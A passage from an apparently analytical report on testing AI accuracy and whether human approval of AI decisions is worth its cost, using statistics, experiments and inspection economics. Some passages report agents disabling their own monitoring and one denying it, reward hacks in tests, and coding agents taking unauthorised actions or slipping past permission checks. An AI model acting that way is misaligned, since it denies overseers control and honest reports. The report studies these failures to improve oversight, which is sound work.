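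These reliability figures change with the base rate, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the vendor tested this AI on 5,000 frauds and 5,000 harmless cases. It would correctly flag 4,500 frauds and wrongly flag 50 harmless cases, so the vendor could truthfully advertise that 99% of the AI's flags were right. At the bank, where fraud is far rarer, only 8% of its flags are right. The bank has to recalculate reliability from its own base rate or measure it on its own cases.

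### How many cases to check

An organisation also needs to know how many cases an accuracy figure is based on. An AI that makes no errors in 20 cases might still be wrong 10% of the time.

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 cases. So if an organisation checks 299 cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

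If an AI makes no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. Sixty cases without an error give an upper bound of about 5%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

Most tests turn up at least one error. The organisation can still use the test, but it then needs more cases to support the same claim.

| Errors found | Approximate upper bound for *n* cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
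|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 773 |

If the organisation checked 299 cases and found one error, the observed error rate would be 0.3%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence would be about 1.6%. The organisation should choose the number of cases before it starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good. It also needs a stricter bound if it tests several release rules on the same cases.

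By this standard, many published tests are tiny. If a model had done all 11 of Epoch's tasks perfectly, the result would show only that its failure rate on such work was below about 24%. GDPx has 206 tasks, fewer than 19 per field on average, and 19 perfect results would still leave an upper bound of nearly 15%. A few failures on tests this small can show that a model isn't ready, but even a perfect score can't show that it is safe to leave unsupervised.

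The 299 cases must also all be real frauds if the bank wants to show that the miss rate is below 1%, and the AI must flag every one. If 10 in every 10,000 cases are fraudulent, the bank would have to examine about 299,000 cases to find that many. Even if the AI flagged all ten frauds in the example above, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

The practical solution is to test the AI on confirmed frauds from past years. This is much cheaper, but it probably overstates the AI's accuracy, because the bank only has records of the frauds that somebody discovered, and those are likely to be the easier ones to detect.

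The test cases also need to be independent. Three hundred alerts from a single attack on one company are closer to one case than to 300, because an AI that gets one of them right will probably get the rest right too. Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent either. GPT-5 gave the same result every time on about two-thirds of the METR tasks near its horizon, so running one task six times reveals much less than running six different tasks.

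### What spoils the measurement

Even a large test can mislead if its cases differ from live ones. Vendors tend to test on complete files with a clear answer, while a bank's live cases include missing documents, unusual customers and criminals who have changed their methods. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks. The best test cases are therefore recent ones that the organisation picks at random from its own queue and that the model has never seen.

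The system under test can also change. A vendor may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a new set of instructions or a new search tool can alter the results as much as a new model. When Epoch published its October results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, newer versions were only weeks away. An organisation should record exactly which version it tested, require the vendor to announce changes, and keep its test cases so that it can run them again. After a change, it should assume that the old result no longer holds until it has rerun the tests, even if the new model ranks higher in general.

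Sometimes nobody is sure of the right answer. Two experienced investigators may disagree about whether a series of payments is suspicious. If the people who supply the answers are wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect AI will appear to have an error rate of about 2%, and no number of test cases will show that it is below 1%. Two people should judge each case separately, without seeing the AI's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. If they often disagree, the organisation also learns that its human standard is lower than it thought. Published tests have this problem too. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed other organisations' benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

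How often approvers agree with the AI is not a reliable measure of its accuracy, because it depends on the approver as much as on the AI. An approver who accepts everything would give any AI a score of 100%. Agreement is still a common shortcut for measuring accuracy, since the software already records every acceptance.

The thousand fraud alerts from the start of the report show how an analyst's acceptance rate can mislead as a measure of the AI's accuracy. The analyst accepted 95.1% of the proposals, and the AI's true accuracy was 95.0%. The figures were close by luck. The analyst let through 20 of the AI's errors and reversed 19 of its correct decisions, so the two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out. If the analyst had stopped all 50 errors but still reversed those 19 correct decisions, the acceptance rate would have been 93.1%, making the same AI look less accurate.

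### Why a supervisor may never find out

An organisation that keeps approval in place and watches what happens may still never learn how accurate the AI is, as Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan showed with a mathematical model. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises their result as showing that people who supervise a machine may fail to learn whether it is better than they are, because of verification bias and a lack of exploration.

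Verification bias arises when the supervisor finds out whether the AI was right after some kinds of decision but not others. For example, an AI might advise a doctor on whether to take a biopsy. If the doctor takes one, the laboratory result shows whether the suspicion was right, but otherwise a missed cancer may not come to light for years. Similarly, a bank that investigates a flagged payment usually finds out whether the flag was right, but if it closes the alert without investigating, it learns nothing unless the customer complains.

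A supervisor could get round this by sometimes investigating a case that looks harmless. But the sensible decision in each such case is to leave it alone, and a doctor could hardly justify a biopsy on a patient who seems healthy just to test software. With this lack of exploration, the supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model may alternate forever between following the machine and overruling it, without ever settling whether it is better. The supervisor can also become convinced that the machine is better when it isn't.

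How far this applies to a real organisation depends on how often the organisation learns of mistakes without looking for them. A card customer will usually report a stolen £900, so a bank eventually hears about many of the frauds it missed. It doesn't get such reports about the money laundering it missed.

Where the correct answer doesn't become known on its own, the organisation has to investigate. It can pick closed cases at random, whatever the AI and the approver thought of them, and have somebody investigate them fully. This is expensive for a bank, while a hospital may have to use a later scan or a follow-up appointment instead of a biopsy. The investigator shouldn't know what the AI proposed, or the check becomes another measure of agreement. Since most closed cases are harmless, the bank can also sample doubtful ones more heavily, as long as it records each case's chance of selection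 and corrects for it in the estimate.

A wrong belief about the AI's accuracy does harm even when people still have to approve its decisions. In Qi and Wang's model, workers divide their effort according to how capable they think the AI is. If they overestimate it, they cut their effort too far, and over a certain range a more capable AI causes the workers and the AI together to produce less. This result is theoretical, but it is a good reason to tell approvers the measured error rate instead of the vendor's.

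### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures whether the AI reached the right answer, but an agent that can run commands, send messages or change settings may also do something unauthorised along the way. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

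Testers can also mistake this sort of behaviour for success. METR's reviewers check the records of its test runs for "reward hacks", in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the scores where necessary. A company that tests an agent on its own work should likewise read what the agent did in each case as well as its answer, and count any step outside the agent's instructions as a failure even if the answer was right.

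The bound on errors also applies to overstepping. After 299 clean records, the company can conclude only that the agent oversteps in fewer than 1% of cases. An agent that handles a thousand cases a day could still overstep several times a day. If a single overstep could wipe a database or empty an account, it is better to withhold the permission than to rely on the test.

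## Measure how many of the AI's errors the approvers catch

After the AI's accuracy, the next thing to measure is the share of its errors that approvers catch. In one large, direct test in software development, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Claude Code can require its user to approve each command, or it can run in "auto mode", in which a separate AI check blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two.

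For the main experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

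The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. An organisation that already has a good automated check should look at the gain from adding a person, because the person's own catch rate includes many errors that the check would have stopped anyway.

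The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, so 5% may be closer to what they catch on a busy day.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked on an artificial project and had no work of their own to lose. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete a month of code, which would make 13.6% too low an estimate for real approvers. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, while many real errors look like ordinary work, which would make the estimate too high.

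Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. A better test would plant several commands in each session and track how each person's responses change.

The article's biggest omission is the wrongful override rate, which it gives for neither the testers nor the check. A useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this experiment.

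### What users do outside the experiment

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work.

Some of those users have changed their minds about what they want, so a rejected plan isn't always a caught error. But a plan is written in ordinary language, appears once, and concerns something the user knows well, whereas a permission prompt may contain a long shell command and appear while the user is thinking about something else. Approvers may therefore catch more errors if an organisation asks them fewer, larger questions.

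Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the skipping mode. Approvers can't catch errors they are never shown, so if they see only half of the AI's errors and stop 60% of those, the true catch rate is 30%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for the auto mode sessions.

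This comparison uses real work, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the auto mode figure would look better than it should.

### Where the automated check fails

The 89% figure applies to commands whose danger is clear from the command itself. The check did much worse when the danger depended on what the user had authorised.

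*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to do things like cancel old computing jobs or delete stale files. Many of the requests leave the limits vague. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81%.

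Part of the problem was that the check never examined some actions. Auto mode allowed edits to files inside the project without review, on the theory that developers can see and undo them later. When the usual command for deleting a stored file was missing, the agent often edited the list of files instead. Among the actions it did examine, the check missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%).

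Anthropic earlier reported a miss rate of 17%, which was measured on a selected set of 52 actions, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). Ji and colleagues warn against comparing that figure with theirs, because their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. It was also synthetic and used a single model.

Newer products had the same weakness. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on recent versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checks approved 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

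In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that nobody had told it. For instance, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checks missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions. They also wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of authorised actions, down from between 10% and 42%.

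Using a stronger model for the check was no substitute. In Claude Code, it cut the misses from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, which would look like a success to anyone who measured only the catch rate. But the stronger model refused to give a verdict on any of the cases that reached its second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

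An automated check is therefore worth considering in place of a human approver for plainly dangerous actions, but it is a poor substitute for actions that are wrong only because they break an unwritten rule. Neither AmPermBench study tested human approvers, so it is unknown whether people would have done better on these actions.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

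Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to a hospital's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

This seems to be because searchers who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. Wanting stronger evidence reduces false reports as well as correct ones. An approver whose AI becomes more accurate may therefore reverse fewer wrong decisions and fewer right ones, so an organisation has to measure both.

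Reading a proposal to close a fraud alert is a different task from searching an image, so a bank shouldn't expect exactly the same percentages. But its approvers will probably also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, a catch rate measured at 5% is likely to be too high.

Approvers also differ from airport screeners in that they see the machine's answer before they decide, which can cause automation bias. An approver may overlook a problem because the AI didn't mention it, or follow the AI's advice despite having seen evidence against it. Qi and Wang cite reviews that found both kinds of error, and a study in which wrong AI outputs led radiologists to make wrong diagnoses in cases they would otherwise have got right. An approver's catch rate can therefore be lower than the same person's accuracy when working alone.

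Fatigue also makes approvers miss errors. Shorter sessions should help with that, but they won't make errors more common or the AI's answer less persuasive. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of the rarity of harmful prompts, because testers who had seen 50 prompts were more tired and had also learned that nearly all the prompts were harmless.

Over months or years, approvers may also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a model, credited to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from the cases where the AI fails and forget while it does the work for them. To keep their skill, people must handle a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. If they learn and forget equally fast, they must handle 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails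 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time.

Those shares are too high for any organisation to accept, because they would cancel most of the AI's benefit. They depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer, which seems too pessimistic. But the direction of the result holds as long as people learn less from a correct answer than from a failure. An organisation that relies on approvers for years should therefore test their skill from time to time.

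### A better AI, the same result

If approvers relax as the AI improves, some of the improvement may be lost. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and had to pick out the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known.

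Some recruiters had no AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it first. They also earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more automatically than those with the 75% accurate AI. Dell'Acqua reports that they were also less accurate, and that experienced recruiters accounted for the difference.

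The difference was small, however. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy of each group from the regression results:

| | AI alone | Recruiter with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups with AI were only one point apart. The gap was statistically significant only on a second measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account, and barely so. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, which might have caused the effect, and doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The experiment is decent evidence that a much better AI doesn't necessarily improve joint decisions, but weak evidence that it makes them worse.

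It is also debatable what the recruiters with the better AI did wrong. If they had paid no attention and accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 85%. In every 100 applications, the AI alone would have made 15 errors, and the recruiters made about 26. Even if they caught none of the AI's errors, they must have reversed about 11 of its 85 correct recommendations, a wrongful override rate of 12%. If they caught five errors, they must have wrongly reversed about 16. They paid too little attention to improve on the AI, but still overrode it often enough to make the results worse.

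*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was about a quarter of a standard deviation and was concentrated in tasks where people made a decision. The combination tended to do better in tasks where people created something.

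The result also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate when working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people who knew birds could presumably tell when the AI was wrong, whereas those judging hotel reviews were close to guessing.

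These experiments used older AI than an organisation would use today, and most tested advice rather than a formal approval step. But if people help mainly where they are better than the AI, approval should help on fewer tasks as AI improves.

### What people know that the AI does not

People can still correct a more accurate AI if they have information it lacks. Petrov did so in 1983 when he judged that five missiles were too few for a real attack. Qi and Wang cite research on demand planning in which a well-designed process combining planners and a forecasting system clearly beat the system alone. A planner might know that a big customer is about to close a factory, which no sales record would show yet.

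The unwritten rules in AmPermBench are also this kind of knowledge. The user who asked the agent to delete old files knew whose files they were willing to delete, but the agent and the check did not. The user could apply that knowledge by reading every deletion and stopping the wrong ones, but it is easier to state the rule at the start. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and reran the tasks, the three agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

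Those rules came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete, whereas a real user would forget some. Even so, an organisation should ask its approvers what they know that the AI doesn't, and put as much of that as possible into the AI's instructions. Approvers can then concentrate on applying what nobody can write down in advance. If they cannot name any such knowledge, they are probably just repeating the AI's work with less time.

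### Why attention becomes more expensive

An organisation might try to solve the problem by paying approvers for accuracy, but the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises this argument by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Checking takes effort, and when errors are rare, that effort nearly always turns out to have been unnecessary.

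Suppose a bank rewards an analyst for each correct final decision, and a careful check catches every error but takes effort the analyst values at £1. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, an analyst who accepts everything unread still earns the reward in 95% of cases. Checking raises that to 100%. For the extra 5% chance of the reward to be worth the effort, the reward must be at least £20. The minimum rises to £100 at an error rate of 1%, and to £1,000 at 0.1%.

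The reward is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. The bank has to pay it on almost every case, including all those the AI got right. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bank would pay £1 million in rewards over a thousand cases to prevent one error.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the minimum payment grows in proportion to 1/*p* whenever pay rises linearly with accuracy. Paying only for a random sample of checked cases doesn't help, because the reward for each checked case must be correspondingly larger.

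They also proved a weaker result for any pay scheme based only on observed accuracy, including bonuses for passing a target. For a worker who cares only about average pay, the minimum payment grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*. Between error rates of 5% and 0.1%, that logarithm grows only 2.3-fold, while 1/*p* grows 50-fold. The payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

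Both results assume that pay can't fall below zero. Otherwise the bank could create the same incentive at little cost by fining an analyst £1,000 for each missed error, though few people would take the job. The proof of the general result also requires one pay scheme to work at every error rate. A bank that redesigned its bonus whenever the AI improved, for example by rewarding a clean record over 1,000 cases instead of 100, might avoid much of the increase, but it would need to learn the correct answer to all 1,000 cases before paying.

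Approvers don't work only for bonuses. A doctor or a fraud investigator may also check carefully out of professional pride or fear of blame. These motives probably raise the starting level of effort, but they too weaken when nearly every check finds nothing.

According to Wharton, firms may delay using better AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. These options are unattractive, and a more useful suggestion is to choose an AI whose errors are predictable. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time but all its errors fall in a known tenth of the cases, approvers can check just that tenth, where 10% of the decisions are wrong.

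### Seeded errors with bonuses

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose making errors less rare. The organisation plants errors and pays approvers a bonus for each one they correct.

Suppose the bank seeds an error in one case in 20 and pays the analyst £20 for each one they stop. The analyst can't tell which cases are seeded, so checking any case brings a 5% chance of £20, which is worth the £1 of effort however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes.

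| AI's error rate | Average pay per case if the bank rewards accuracy | Average pay per case with seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £20 | £1 |
| 1% | £100 | £1 |
| 0.1% | £1,000 | £1 |

In the general version, a share *ρ* of cases are seeded and the bonus is *b*. An approver who makes effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*) and bears a burden, measured in money, of *c*(*e*). The approver increases effort until a little more would add as much burden as expected bonus, which happens when *ρ* × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*). This equation doesn't include the AI's accuracy. The bank can raise effort by seeding more cases or paying a larger bonus.

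The bank could instead pay £1,000 for each real error caught, which would also average about £1 per case at an error rate of 0.1%. But an analyst would check about a thousand cases for each payment, and the bank would have to raise the sum every time the AI improved. With seeded errors, analysts would be paid more regularly. Seeding may also counteract the rare-target effect, since approvers see errors more often.

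The scheme fails if approvers can recognise the seeded errors, because they will then check only those. Yin and colleagues recommend using real mistakes by the AI that somebody later corrected, since these look like its other mistakes. An organisation without enough of them can alter correct outputs, but the changes have to be plausible.

An approver can also earn every bonus by rejecting everything. The labelling tasks in their paper mostly avoid this problem, because someone labelling an image has to supply the right label to earn the bonus. The bank should therefore also plant proposals it knows are correct, and deduct money for rejecting them.

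The paper's experiments test the scheme only on simulated workers, who respond to pay exactly as the theory predicts. Before relying on bonuses, a bank should run a small trial with real approvers to see whether the catch rate rises.

### How to measure the two rates

Seeded errors are also the most direct way to measure the catch rate, with or without a bonus. A bank could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past cases in which the AI was wrong and an investigation later settled the truth. Include both missed frauds and false alarms.
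2. Collect past cases in which the AI was right, to measure wrongful overrides.
3. Mix both sets into the live queue at random, in the usual format, and make sure that no decision on them can reach a customer.
4. Tell approvers that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones they are.
5. Record each decision, the time it took, and how many cases the approver had already handled that day.
6. Calculate the catch rate and the wrongful override rate for each kind of case.

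The last step matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. The analyst in the first example caught 25 of the AI's 36 false alarms (69%) but only 5 of its 14 missed frauds (36%), for an overall rate of 60%. A bank that tested its approvers only with planted false alarms would think they catch missed frauds nearly twice as often as they do.

The bank needs a fair number of seeded errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If approvers stop 60 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%. With 400 seeded errors and the same catch rate, it narrows to between 55% and 65%. To compare catch rates for missed frauds and false alarms, or for mornings and afternoons, the bank needs that many errors in each group. At 20 seeded errors a week, reaching 100 takes five weeks.

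Planting more errors speeds up the measurement but can distort the result. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the bank plants errors in another 10%, approvers will see errors about ten times as often as usual and may become more alert. Their catch rate could then fall once the test ends. A bank that wants to know its normal catch rate should plant few errors over a long period. If it intends to plant errors permanently, it can measure the catch rate while planting them at whatever rate it plans to keep.

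The difficulty of the test errors matters as much as their number. A proposal to close an alert on an account that has just sent its whole balance abroad would test whether approvers are paying attention, but not whether they can spot a skilled fraudster. The bank should include easy and hard errors in roughly the proportions in which the AI makes them. Past cases will still underrepresent the hardest errors, as they do in tests of the AI itself.

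The bank can use real reversals to check the wrongful override rate. There are usually few of them, 49 in the first example, so it can investigate every one, again without telling the investigator which answer the AI proposed.

The bank should repeat the measurement after any large change in the AI's accuracy or the approvers' workload. The catch rate depends on both the approvers and their queue, so it can change even if the staff stay the same.

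### What approvers need

Approvers may have a low catch rate because they didn't have a fair chance to find the errors, not because they are bad at their jobs.

The simplest thing to check is whether the approvers have enough time. Five analysts working eight hours each have 2,400 minutes a day between them. If they must review 1,000 proposals a day, they have 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can do only 240. Telling them to be more careful won't give them more time, so the bank has to hire more people or choose which proposals they read.

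Approvers also need evidence that doesn't come from the AI's own account of the case. Yang and colleagues tested automated checks on commands to cancel computing jobs. A command may contain only the job's number, which doesn't show whose job it is. Even with clear rules, checks given only the commands missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations. When they were also given the earlier results that listed each job's owner, they missed 4%. A human approver who sees only "close alert: consistent with customer's travel" has much the same problem, and needs the transactions and the travel record from the bank's own systems.

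The order in which approvers see the evidence may matter too. Claude Code's check does not see the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot sway the result. An approver could similarly look at the records and form a view before opening the AI's explanation, as radiologists did with ImageChecker. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to undo.

Finally, approvers must be able to refuse. In one of the tests with explicit rules, Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, then approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. A person with a long queue and an impatient manager can easily reason the same way. The organisation should make lack of authorisation a sufficient reason to refuse and exclude the time spent on refusals from approvers' productivity targets.

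## Calculate whether approval is worth its cost

Once an organisation knows how often its AI is wrong and what share of those errors its approvers catch, it can calculate whether approval saves more than it costs. Factories have long used a similar calculation to decide whether to inspect parts.

### Deming's inspection rule

The best-known version comes from W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers. A factory compares the share of its parts that are defective with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. If the share is higher, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is lower, the factory should inspect none.

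SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 for every 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction, although the same rate would not have justified testing the circuits.

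Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, derived the same threshold two decades before Deming's book. The factory should inspect either every item or none, because each inspection costs the same and prevents the same average loss. If the defect rate is unknown, their plan is to inspect items one at a time and stop once the factory has found few enough defects for the number inspected. This supports starting a new AI system with human approval of every decision.

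The rule only works if the defect rate is stable. SPC for Excel warns that a factory that stops inspecting must still check enough parts to know that the supplier's process hasn't changed. Such checks matter at least as much for an AI system, which can change overnight when the vendor updates the model.

Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, applied the rule to several real cases and found that some never reached that point. Likewise, an organisation shouldn't assume that its approval requirement is temporary.

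### Allowing for approvers' mistakes

Deming's rule assumes that inspectors find every defect and never reject a good part. Approvers do miss errors and sometimes reverse correct decisions, so the rule needs two more terms. Approval pays when

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *o* · *M*

where

- *p* is the AI's error rate
- *d* is the approvers' catch rate
- *L* is the average loss from an error that takes effect
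- *c* is the cost of one review
- *o* is the wrongful override rate
- *M* is the average loss from a wrongful override.

The left side is the loss an average review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the average harm it does. If approvers catch every error and never change a correct decision, the formula reduces to Deming's rule.

Suppose a review costs $5 and an error costs $2,000. With perfect approvers, approval saves money if the AI is wrong more than 0.25% of the time. If approvers catch only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the break-even error rate rises to 1.8%. If they also reverse 0.5% of correct decisions, at a cost of $200 each, it rises to 2.2%.

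| Catch rate | Break-even error rate, no wrongful overrides | Break-even error rate, 0.5% wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| 60% | 0.42% | 0.50% |
| 30% | 0.83% | 1.0% |
| 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

An AI with an error rate of 1% should therefore need approval if approvers catch 60% of its errors, but not if they catch only 13.6%. An organisation also needs enough test cases to tell whether its AI's error rate is above the level at which approval becomes worthwhile. Showing that an error rate is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 cases without an error.

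Wrongful overrides can matter more than they do in this table. Yin and colleagues calculate the error rate after review as *p*(1 − *d*), which assumes that approvers never reverse a correct decision. For the bank's thousand fraud alerts, the formula gives 2%, but the actual rate was 3.9% because the analyst also reversed 19 correct decisions.

The bank should do the calculation separately for each kind of proposal. Suppose a missed fraud costs £900 and a false alarm costs £50. When the AI proposed closing an alert, the analyst caught five frauds that the AI would have missed and raised 16 false alarms, for a net saving of £3,700 over 878 proposals, or about £4.20 each. When the AI proposed flagging fraud, the analyst cleared 25 false alarms but released three real frauds, for a net loss of £1,450 even before paying the analyst. An average over all the alerts would have hidden this loss. The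 bank would want more data before acting on it, because only three frauds were released.

### Why the benefit falls faster than the error rate

Halving the AI's error rate usually cuts the benefit of approval by more than half, because approvers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time and approvers catch 60% of its errors. With the same $2,000 loss, an average review prevents $24 of losses. If the error rate falls to 1% and the catch rate falls to 40%, a review prevents only $8, a third as much. An organisation that updates the error rate in the formula but not the catch rate will therefore tend to keep requiring approval for too long. Paying approvers more to stay alert would raise *c*, and raise it further as errors become rarer, according to Wharton.

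The catch rate can also change within a day. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems*, an early model of where to place inspectors on a production line, distinguished inspectors with known, constant error rates from erratic ones. Approvers are often erratic. For example, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers was about 17% early in a session and 5% late in one. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the other costs are as in the example, a review with a 17% catch rate prevents $6.80 of losses and costs about $6, including overrides. With a 5% catch rate, it prevents only $2 of losses.

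Deming's all-or-nothing result doesn't apply here, because each review makes later ones less useful. Requiring approval for a few cases could save money even though requiring it for every case would lose money.

### Drop the approval or repair it

If approvers catch few errors, an organisation can conclude either that approval is useless or that its approval process is broken. It can't use the formula to decide which is right, because the formula covers only the current process.

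Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, describes a calculation that put the best workload for an inspector at 60 items a day. At that rate, the company would have struggled to find enough inspectors, or room for them. The statistician suggested better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, and after a trial the best workload had tripled. Deming's point was that the original calculation found the best workload under the existing conditions, which management could change.

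An organisation should therefore compare keeping the approval as it is, repairing it, and dropping it. Suppose better evidence and more time would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 60% and the cost of a review from $5 to $8. The table shows the average net gain per case compared with having no approval.

| | AI wrong 1% of the time | AI wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval as it is | –$3.27 | –$4.64 |
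| Repair approval | +$3.01 | –$3.00 |
| Drop approval | $0 | $0 |

Keeping a weak approval process is the worst choice in both columns. The organisation should repair the process at an error rate of 1% and drop it at 0.5%. Before dropping it, the organisation should check whether a cheaper repair is possible. Cachon similarly says in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier for people improves the outcome.

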